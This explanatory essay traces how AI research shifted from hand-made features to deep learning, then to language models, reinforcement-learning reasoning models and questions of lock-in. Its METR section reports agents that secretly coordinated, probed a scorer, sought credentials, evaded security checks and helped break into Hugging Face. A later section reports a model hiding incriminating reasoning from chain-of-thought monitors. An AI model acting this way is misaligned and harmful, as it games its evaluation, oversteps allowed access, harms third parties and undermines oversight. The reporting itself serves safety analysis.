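The runner-up in 2012 relied on "features", quantities that people had designed to capture useful properties of an image, such as the direction of its edges. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) includes an interview with the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who started graduate school just before the change. He remembered that theorists talked as if all the progress lay in learning algorithms, while people who worked with images said that one great hand-made feature mattered more than any difference between algorithms. With deep learning, the program learned the features too. A specialist who had spent ten years designing them had a skill that was losing its value, much as people who wrote pronunciation rules had in the 1980s.

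### The price of carrying on

To study how established researchers responded to the rise of deep learning, Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 scientists who had published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences. They tracked these scientists' papers at both conferences until 2022.

They measured persistence by how closely a scientist's papers in one year resemble all that scientist's earlier ones. A language model trained on scientific papers turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on related subjects. The researchers then scored the similarity between the new papers and the old from 0 to 100. A scientist usually has more old papers than new ones, which would distort the comparison, so they used a random sample of old papers equal in number to the new ones, repeated this 1,000 times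 and took the average. The typical score was about 41. The score depends on method as well as subject, so someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had previously tackled with another method would score lower.

Impact was a paper's citation rank among all the papers at the same conference that year, also from 0 to 100. In simplified form, the main regression is

$$\text{Impact}_{i,t}=\beta_1 P_{i,t}+\beta_2\,(P_{i,t}\times\text{Post}_t)+\text{controls}+\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

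Here $P_{i,t}$ is the persistence of scientist $i$ in year $t$, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs anything constant about a scientist, such as talent, so the regression in effect compares each person's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. The term $\gamma_t$ absorbs anything that affected everyone in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the unexplained remainder. The controls are the scientist's impact in the previous year and the number, citation record and familiarity of the co-authors.

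Before 2013, persistence made practically no difference to impact ($\beta_1$ = −0.002 in the fullest version of the regression). After 2013, each extra point of persistence went with 0.177 percentile points less impact, and this figure ranges from 0.163 to 0.204 in other versions. If a scientist's persistence score was ten points higher in a given year, that year's papers were expected to rank about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. The same ten points went with 0.28 more papers a year.

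This is a small penalty, and the regression explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in impact. The penalty also appeared late, as the yearly estimate stays close to zero until 2015 and reaches −0.276 only in 2022. A scientist who looked at the citations in 2014 would have seen no sign that carrying on was a mistake.

Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly, though this is true mainly of those who wrote many papers. Each additional paper in the previous year went with 3.2 points more persistence, while a citation rank ten places higher went with only 0.15 points more. Large teams and people who had often worked together also changed less. Across the whole group, the share of new co-authors rose after 2013, which suggests that many scientists learned the new methods from co-authors who already knew them.

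Staying in the same research area could be sensible. The number of papers multiplied by their citation rank rises with persistence even after 2013, because the extra papers more than make up for the lower rank. A department that counts publications would also reward persistence.

However, the link between persistence and output may be partly an artefact. Grouping ten papers evens out the peculiarities of each one, so two groups of ten by the same author can look more alike than two single papers would. Comparing groups of equal size does not remove this effect. A typical increase in persistence was associated with 0.25 more papers a year under a version of the original measure that looked back only five years, but with 0.08 more under a simpler measure based on 30 topics. The topic measure could have the same problem.

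None of this shows that changing direction causes a scientist to be cited more. Those who moved furthest may have had the skills that transferred best to deep learning. If so, colleagues who copied them would have gained less. In one of several other comparisons, the researchers paired 926 persistent scientists with less persistent ones who had similar records before 2013. The persistent ones had about one percentile point less impact, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated that the declining popularity of people's topics accounts for about a fifth of the penalty.

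Departures also make the penalty harder to estimate. The number of scientists in the group who published in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of that fall results from the study's design, since everyone in the group had published by 2012 and many never published again. Only 2,739 of the 5,359 entered the main impact regression. Those who left had mostly published little. The penalty grows slightly, to 0.193, if one assumes that they would have kept their earlier level of impact, and disappears if one assumes that they had no impact at all. The second assumption is implausible, because other scientists went on citing their earlier papers.

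Persistence here means that a scientist's work resembled their own earlier work, so persistent scientists did not necessarily refuse deep learning. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades and must have been among the most persistent people in the field. Scientists whose earlier work was slightly closer than average to deep learning published more after 2013 than those slightly further away, and if anything they changed direction less. Persistence helped scientists who were already using the right method, but nobody could identify that method with certainty in 2005.

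### How a minority became the establishment

In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Only 65 of the 5,359 scientists submitted work to the first meeting, but they wrote or co-wrote 77.3 per cent of the papers it accepted. Within a few years ICLR had joined ICML and NeurIPS as one of the three leading machine learning conferences.

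A new conference lets a minority choose its own reviewers. Established reviewers tend to demand more evidence for unfamiliar claims, which is reasonable in each case but slows a new approach as a whole. Many of ICLR's founders, though, were already central figures at the older conferences. Most of the field did not move to ICLR, which published only 6.8 per cent of the group's papers in its first five years, but ICML and NeurIPS came to resemble it. Bao and colleagues extracted the ten most distinctive words from every abstract and found that the gap between the older conferences' vocabulary and ICLR's shrank over the decade. They cannot tell how much of this was due to reviewers and how much to authors submitting different work.

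Deep learning did not bring a mass replacement of researchers at first, as the share of first-time authors at the older conferences did not jump after 2013. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues have found that outsiders enter a field after its stars die, but in AI outsiders found room while most of the stars were still publishing.

Companies took up deep learning faster than universities could. In March 2013 Google bought a small firm that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up a few months earlier, and all three went to work for Google. Facebook put LeCun in charge of a new AI laboratory that December. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that combined deep networks with reinforcement learning, and in May the Chinese search company Baidu hired Ng. Other early members of the CIFAR programme later held senior research posts at Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm. Bengio was the main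 exception and stayed at his university in Montreal.

These jobs gave a few dozen specialists access to more data and computers than any grant could have bought, and students could see from them what to study. Koch and Peterson argue that large technology firms were by then starting to replace government as the main outside influence on AI research. In 2013 several rich companies were bidding against each other, so one company's refusal to bid would have mattered far less than ARPA's preferences had in the 1960s.

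### Did anyone steer it?

Deep learning's takeover was fast only if measured from 2012, which was 26 years after the paper on backpropagation and eight years after CIFAR agreed to Hinton's programme. Companies reacted to the 2012 results within months, but the leading conferences took most of a decade to follow.

This shift was more deliberate than any earlier one. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio wanted neural networks to succeed, so they kept working on them, trained students in the method and set up a conference for it. Their efforts probably determined when the shift happened and who ended up in charge. But they also depended on things that others had made for other reasons, chiefly graphics cards and a large collection of labelled photographs. Koch and Peterson attribute the takeover to data and computing rather than any major intellectual advance, but researchers needed several improvements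 in training methods before they could make good use of either.

Unlike safety researchers, the deep learning minority also did not have to persuade anyone to change how they measured progress, or challenge the framework of optimizing an objective. It won on a benchmark that its rivals already accepted, and deep learning still minimized a loss function.

The programme that Hinton and his colleagues proposed to CIFAR in 2004 aimed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Safety was not its purpose, but Hinton now spends much of his time on the dangers of AI, and complains that far more people work on improving these systems than on preventing them from getting out of control.

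## Did language models move AI away from goal-directed optimisation?

In the years after AlexNet, the most celebrated AI systems played games. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play Atari video games from screen images, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. By 2019, agents from OpenAI and DeepMind had beaten professionals at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Many people at the leading laboratories expected general intelligence to come from agents that learned to earn rewards in harder and more varied environments. These agents were clear examples of goal-directed optimisation, since they chose moves for their expected effect on a score.

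Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, now thinks the focus on games was a misstep. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that for a few years "everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games", including OpenAI. He could not see how games would lead to something like an accountant, who has to deal with the real world. His own project, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse, was part of Universe, an OpenAI programme that collected video games and web tasks for agents to practise on. Universe failed, but John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, still calls the idea "deeply correct" in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, an interview summary.

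One likely reason for the failure is that an agent that learns from rewards can't learn anything until it receives one. Suppose that booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from 20 options. An agent that starts by acting at random will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. Many games avoid this problem by awarding points along the way, but few office tasks provide rewards for partial progress.

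### Learning to predict text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, without the kind of rewards used to train game-playing agents. It had 175 billion adjustable weights, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Users set it a task by typing an instruction or a few examples, and it continued the text with no change to its weights. On some tests it matched systems trained for that one task, and on others it still did badly. But users could give it a new task in a paragraph of text, whereas a game-playing agent needed a new environment and a new reward for each task. Attention and money moved to language models over the next few years.

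This did not follow a central plan. Schulman remembers early OpenAI as groups of one to three people who followed their own research taste, and he thinks a small team could have built ChatGPT as early as 2018. If he is right, the timing depended more on what researchers believed in than on the hardware they had.

GPT-3's training minimised the average of a penalty for each word:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

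Here $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the words (or fragments of words) in the text, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. If the text is "list the ships in port" and the model gives "port" a probability of 0.15, the penalty for that word is $-\ln 0.15$, or about 1.9. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives $P(W)$, the quantity Jelinek's group at IBM needed for speech recognition. IBM estimated each word's probability from the two previous words, while GPT-3 could use about 2,000.

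For GPT-3, as for the spam filter, the optimising happened only in training. In use, the model calculated probabilities for the next word, and a simple procedure picked a word using them. Neither step required comparing the effects that different words would have on the reader.

Its training did not encourage such a comparison either. The text already existed, so no prediction could change what came next, and the model could reduce its loss only by matching the text. Suppose the text records a chess game between two beginners, and Black is about to lose a queen through a careless move. A good predictor gives that move a high probability, even though a good chess program would avoid it. A predictor therefore need not pursue a goal of its own, but the training objective cannot guarantee that it won't, as the agent that ran past its coin showed.

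### A simulator of characters

Safety researchers had no good category for such a system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, writers in the 2010s had argued over three designs: agents, which pursue a goal without further instructions; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which only answer questions. In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus argued in an essay, *Simulators*, that GPT was none of these and was closer to a simulation engine that can produce many characters, or "simulacra". If someone types the opening of a coal company lawyer's letter or a climate protester's speech, the model continues as that character. Either character may have aims and plan how to achieve them, but the network that produces both does not favour either one's aims.

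On this reading, GPT has no single goal. The danger depends on which characters people prompt it to simulate and how capable those characters are, rather than on one fixed objective that the builders got wrong. That would make Russell's warning about omissions less relevant to language models, though it would not make the models safe.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* challenges the assumption that the text a model is trained to predict already exists. Suppose ChatGPT gives a good explanation of a formula, people repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. The calculation that produced the explanation now predicts the text better, so training strengthens it. Over several generations, training could favour calculations that make the world's writing more like what they produce, without any model planning this. The mechanism is possible, but the effect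 may be weak because each round takes a new training run and any one explanation competes with everything else that people write.

A simpler objection is that the simulator reading best describes a network trained only to predict, and companies soon stopped selling those as their main product. OpenAI released ChatGPT within three months of the essay, after further training on human ratings had given it the fairly steady character of a helpful assistant. Two years later, companies were also training models to succeed at tasks.

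### The return of reinforcement learning

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", in September 2024. It wrote out a long chain of thought before answering, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve those chains. OpenAI gave few details of the training, but *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described the training of that company's own reasoning model in much more detail.

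DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and training made the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, for instance, the average score is 0.25. Leaving out a rescaling step, training then pushes the right attempts up with a strength of 0.75 and the wrong ones down with a strength of 0.25. The aim is to maximise

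$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is everything the model writes in response, and $R$ is the reward, which depends mainly on the final answer.

DeepSeek tested an experimental version, R1-Zero, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. The model's single attempts were right 15.6 per cent of the time before this training and 71.0 per cent afterwards. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the figure to 86.7 per cent. The competition had only 30 problems that year. All had whole-number answers, so the improvement is mainly evidence about tasks whose results are easy to check.

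The prediction loss trains a model to predict the word somebody wrote, whereas DeepSeek's reward favours words that belong to successful attempts. Training therefore went back to favouring choices for their consequences, as it had with AlphaGo. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* also describes reinforcement learning as the technology behind both AlphaGo and the reasoning models.

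Text prediction, which had looked like an alternative to goal-directed agents, gave reinforcement learning a much better starting point than earlier agents had. Suppose a model that has read many accounts of people booking flights has a one in two chance of choosing each correct action, instead of one in 20. It will complete all ten actions about once in 1,000 attempts, often enough to learn from.

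Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward Is Enough*, saw this as the start of a new period. Their *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicted that agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. They placed AlphaGo in an earlier era of simulation and dated an era of human data from GPT-3, as TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* explains. In this scheme, the language models of the early 2020s were an interlude between two periods of reinforcement learning.

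### Paying for finished work

Customers also had reason to prefer agents, since a company that wants its invoices reconciled has little use for a model that only describes the result. On a job of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish without a mistake in about 37 per cent of cases, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will do so in about 90 per cent. The difference in accuracy per step is small, but it determines whether a customer can leave the job to the model. Rewarding a model for finished jobs trains it on what customers pay for.

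Some jobs also come with their own test, such as the checks a piece of software has to pass, which makes a reward easy to calculate. By 2026 agents could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks, according to the *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's flagship model in September 2026, credits large investments in both text prediction and reinforcement learning, and advertises the model for using computers, browsing, writing software and doing professional work. Universe's designers had wanted much the same abilities ten years earlier. An advertisement is only indirect evidence of why a company chose a training method, but one advantage of this explanation is that it doesn't require anyone to have preferred goal-directed systems for their own sake.

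### Agents with impossible tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw, and accidentally included some impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents meant to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them took part, mostly to look for other ways to reach their goal of a passing score, and about 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

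The agents were mainly looking for clues to how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and it tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, though METR had no time to check the labels in detail. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scoring to include a check on how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set one up.

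This is strong evidence that some language-model agents will pursue a result flexibly, through several intermediate aims, when the obvious route is blocked. It also bears on Russell's claim that capable machines will acquire resources or prevent interference to achieve their objectives. The agents did acquire resources, and the same labelling tagged 66 of the 100 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. They also worked around automated security checks, but METR found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about how to hide from people.

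Some agents risked their own runs to gather information for the others, which a system that only maximised its own score would not normally do. A few thought they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose, but many shared what they found with no clear benefit to their own task. A defender of the simulator reading could say that the agents were playing members of a hacking team, a familiar kind of character in their training text. METR did not test this idea, and it would not change the effect on Hugging Face.

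Ethical objections appeared in the agents' reasoning but rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. A third justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it". METR ran an automated search of about 1,300 transcripts and found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

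METR's investigation cannot establish where this behaviour came from, because the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The scope also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the incident to an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The tasks also told the agents to hack something. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that a benchmark with so many impossible tasks was a significant cause. Others objected that METR had to rely on OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts.

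Milder misbehaviour extends beyond one prototype, however. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Reinforcement learning on finished tasks is a plausible cause, but confirming this would require comparing models trained with and without it.

### Reasoning that people can read

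METR could study the agents' motives because the agents had written down much of their reasoning in something close to English. Researchers had found that a model solves harder problems if it writes out its reasoning. Companies then trained models to do more of this because it improved their performance, and nobody had designed it as a safety measure.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why the reasoning appears in the model's text. In a transformer, information passes up through a fixed number of layers for each word, and it can return to the bottom only through a word the model writes. A model with 100 layers can perform about 100 processing steps in a row before it has to write something. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Because the model first learned from human writing, it usually uses words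 in their ordinary sense, so another program can read the text and flag signs of intended misbehaviour.

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several safety organisations wrote the paper, and they called this opportunity fragile. A model may leave out the part of its reasoning that matters, and some harmful acts need little reasoning. More reinforcement learning could make the written reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because right answers are rewarded whether or not anyone can understand the reasoning. Training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable could make the text a less faithful record. New network designs could let models think at length without words. The researchers asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

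*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. DeepSeek had already found that R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so it added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1. The reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

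Other developers may not make that choice. In a passage reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton say human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for a machine's reasoning, and they expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones.

OpenAI's difficulty in 2026 seems to be more that models can leave relevant information out of their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower across most output lengths.

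OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The decline in monitorability makes that figure hard to assess. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less there would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

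The decline came despite a warning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues co-wrote the 2025 paper. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) adds that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once before producing a word. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because competitors might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

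### Keeping what nobody planned

Language models moved AI partly away from goal-directed optimisation for about four years. OpenAI built GPT-3 because larger models did better on a wide range of tasks, and nobody steered the change for safety. It was luck that a predictor does not have to choose actions for their results. The field then partly returned to goals because rewarding models for finishing tasks made a more useful product, and nobody had to argue for that change either.

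For anyone who wants to steer the field, how easily it returned to goal-directed optimisation may matter more than why. DeepSeek trained a model for results by continuing to train a predictor it already had, without needing a new kind of network. If campaigners had persuaded every laboratory in 2020 to build only predictors, they would have achieved little unless they had also controlled what companies did with the predictors afterwards.

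Readable reasoning is a more modest thing to protect, and conditions for protecting it were unusually good. People noticed its value while it still existed, researchers at competing companies agreed it was worth keeping, and METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Monitorability still fell in OpenAI's flagship model within 14 months of the joint warning. A company that gives up some performance to keep its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to one that does not. This is the best argument for Kokotajlo's proposal to hold the whole industry to the same standard.

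## Is the dominant approach locked in, or is it simply better?

Deep learning has kept its lead since 2012, through the turn to language models and the return of reinforcement learning. It may simply work better than anything else, or the field may be locked in, meaning that deep learning stays dominant because past adoption has made it hard to abandon. The difference matters to people who want a safer alternative. If deep learning is simply better, they must find an alternative that works as well or persuade others to accept worse performance. If the field is locked in, a good alternative may already exist and need only money and time to catch up. Both explanations can be partly true, because a method usually improves when thousands of people work on it.

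### How a worse method can win

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined two technologies, A and B, that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment. Some, called R-agents, naturally prefer A, and others, called S-agents, naturally prefer B. To an R-agent the two technologies are worth

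$$\text{A: } a_R+r\,n_A \qquad\qquad \text{B: } b_R+r\,n_B$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, $r$ is the value that each of them adds, and $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$ because R-agents prefer A. An R-agent will nevertheless choose B once B's lead is large enough:

$$n_B-n_A>\frac{a_R-b_R}{r}$$

The same holds for S-agents with A and B swapped. If both types of agent are equally likely to arrive, one technology's lead will eventually pass the threshold, and from then on everyone chooses the leader. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* adds that the order in which agents arrive can decide which technology wins.

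Suppose research groups are choosing between two methods, A and B (the figures are invented). R groups initially value A at 10 and B at 6, and S groups the other way round. Each group that adopts A adds 1 to A's value for everyone. Each group that adopts B adds 2 to B's value, because B has more room to improve. (Arthur's basic model gives both technologies the same rate.) If the first five groups are all R groups, they choose A. If the sixth is an S group, A is now worth 11 to it and B is still worth 10, so it also chooses A, as does every later group. After 20 groups, A is worth 30 to an R group and 26 to an S group. If those 20 had chosen B, it would be worth 46 and 50, so everyone is worse off with A, even though each group chose the method that was worth more to it at the time.

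Such accidents need not be common. If each new group is equally likely to be R or S, this field settles on A in about 8 per cent of cases and on the better method in the rest.

The example also shows why it is cheaper to intervene early. Just after the fifth group has chosen A, a payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade an S group to choose B. After 20 groups have chosen, the payment would have to exceed 16, and the next S group would still need more than 14. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in. In simulations of his model, *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (2009) found that forcing a market out of one technology led to lock-in on the other rather than a balance between them. A campaign against a monoculture, a field in which nearly all work follows one approach, could therefore create another monoculture.

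Lock-in also depends on how much each adopter adds to a technology's appeal. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated a market of 10,000 adopters and found that lock-in often failed to occur when this effect was half as strong. *Dynamic modeling of competing technology designs, pricing and consumer dynamics* (2007) explains that when a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, it ends up sharing the market with its competitor. Adopters in Arthur's model choose only once, whereas researchers can change their minds, as Carnegie Mellon's speech group did when it took up statistical methods. Applying the model to AI requires showing that past work on neural networks makes further work on them more rewarding.

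### Chips that suit some ideas

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks benefited in this way, since AlexNet was trained on graphics processors made for video games.

The transformer is a good example of how the lottery works within deep learning. The recurrent networks that came before it read a text one word at a time, so their work grows in proportion to its length. A transformer compares every word with every other word, so its work grows with the square of the length, as Koch and Peterson point out. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The transformer looks wasteful on paper, but in training it can process all the words at once, which graphics processors do well, while a recurrent network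 has to finish one word before it starts the next.

*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses "spiking" networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as neurons in the brain do. These networks use much less energy than ordinary artificial networks. Researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, but they never caught on, largely because standard computers run them badly.

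Companies now design chips specifically for deep learning, so the fit between the two is no longer a matter of luck. Hooker argues that this specialisation makes it increasingly expensive to pursue other approaches. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models, warning that hardware optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines a whole passage at once. The warning is reasonable, but the example is weak because text diffusion models are themselves neural networks, often transformers, and run on much the same chips. A method that did not consist mainly of large matrix multiplications would be at a far greater disadvantage.

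Researchers can also influence which chips manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would help create a market for them. This seems more likely to work for a company that can commit to buying the chips than for a university group that can only publish the software.

### Tests that suit the incumbent

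Methods also differ in how quickly they improve with more data. Suppose a simple statistical method classifies 80 per cent of photographs correctly after training on 1,000 examples, and a neural network only 60 per cent. After training on a million, the statistical method reaches 85 per cent and the network 95 per cent. Which method is better depends on how many training examples the test provides, and Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of deep learning changed how many researchers think it should provide.

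Before 2012 the established contest in image recognition was PASCAL VOC, which in 2010 had 19,737 images in 20 categories. The ImageNet competition began that year as a "taster" alongside it, with 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. When ImageNet's creators first presented it, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before they could recognise one well. After AlexNet, many people took the value of huge datasets for granted. Researchers at OpenAI found that the computing power behind leading results doubled about every two years until 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards, which means that annual growth rose from about 1.4-fold to about elevenfold.

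Dotan and Milli conclude that testing models with plentiful data and computing power biases the comparison in favour of deep learning. They also point out that people could have good reasons, such as privacy or lower energy use, to prefer other conditions. But the history they recount suggests that these conditions were not decisive at first. Schmidhuber's team had won four other computer-vision contests with deep networks in the 16 months before AlexNet's victory, and the traffic-sign contest, at least, involved far fewer images than ImageNet. Large datasets increased an advantage that deep networks already had and made it harder to ignore.

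Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, point out that an established method today also benefits from years of tuned settings, training recipes and software. A new method has to recreate much of this just to become comparable. Their example is machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until about 2014. The example doesn't clearly show that this handicap caused the delay, though. Lotfi and colleagues agree that neural translation needed computers, data and training methods that did not exist in 1997, so it would have lost even a perfectly fair test then.

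They also mention a case that partly contradicts their argument. In 2014, "Generative Adversarial Nets" introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that the work was strong enough. The conference still accepted it, which would not have happened if the field cared only about scores. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

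*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the newer version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes a mutual dependence between deep learning and benchmarks. Large networks do well on accuracy tests, which makes those tests look like a good measure of progress. It is also hard to inspect how a large network reaches its answers, so reviewers find it harder to judge one in any other way. Rule-based systems lose much of their appeal under these conditions, because accuracy tests don't measure how easy a system is to check.

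### Who owns the data and the machines

Few research groups can now make their own tests. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues studied about 130 research communities, each working on one kind of task, and counted which datasets their papers used. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview about that work, Koch says that about 12 of some 400 institutions created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all usage. Usage had been growing more concentrated since 2015. Communities created some datasets of their own, but they more often used ones made for a different task.

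Koch suggests that researchers may use a well-known dataset even when they know of a more suitable one, because reviewers recognise it. If so, a dataset attracts users partly because it already has them, as in Arthur's model. But he stresses that the study measured only how concentrated dataset use was. It did not test whether that concentration had distorted progress or harmed anyone.

The companies that own the largest datasets and computers also have reasons to keep scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that more data and computing power might bring smaller gains over time, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. A research manager who has to justify next year's budget would probably choose scaling even if a new approach had a higher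 expected value.

These choices influence academics too, since companies hire their students and provide much of their data and computing. According to Lotfi and colleagues, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) concluded that the field had come to concentrate on fewer themes. Research that involved companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it specialised in methods that need a lot of data and computing. This fits lock-in, but companies would also concentrate on those methods if they were simply the ones that worked.

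### What happened to the rivals

The most direct evidence of a monoculture is Koch and Peterson's keyword count, which covers 14 leading conferences from 1993 to 2018. They estimated how fast new papers appeared on each of five approaches.

Before 2012, the popular approaches changed every few years. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines, which separate two categories by the widest possible margin, took over in the mid-1990s, and more flexible Bayesian models became strong competitors in the 2000s. With the data and computers of the time, all of these methods were reasonably competitive in accuracy, and each had other strengths. In 2013, research on neural networks began growing rapidly, while publication rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

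Because the field was growing, a constant number of papers per year meant a shrinking share of the total. For example, the share of a method used in 200 papers a year falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent if the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 8,000.

Koch and Peterson say that deep learning grew at the expense of other research. Their graph supports this only in relative terms, since the number of papers on the old methods stayed roughly the same. The new money and people went to deep learning, but the old communities did not collapse. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to revive one of them, because some people still have the expertise. However, the count stops in 2018, before large language models, and a keyword search does not distinguish papers that develop a method from those that merely mention it.

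More importantly, both explanations predict this graph. Researchers would have flocked to neural networks in 2013 whether they were locking themselves in or had found something better.

### The case that deep learning is better

The best-known argument that the winning approaches won because they were better is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which was satisfying and helped in the short run, but progress eventually levelled off. The breakthroughs came from general methods, mainly search and learning, that could use ever larger amounts of computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that improve with more computing get better every year without any new ideas, while methods that depend on experts'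 knowledge improve only as fast as people can add more.

Sutton's argument explains a lot of AI's history, including the fate of expert systems and of hand-designed image features. It explains less about deep learning in particular, because any method that used more computing equally well would satisfy it, and Sutton did not claim that neural networks were the only such method. The argument also assumes that computing is a single thing that gets cheaper for everybody, but graphics processors specifically made parallel arithmetic cheap. If manufacturers had spent those years improving chips for spiking networks instead, the same argument might have favoured a different method.

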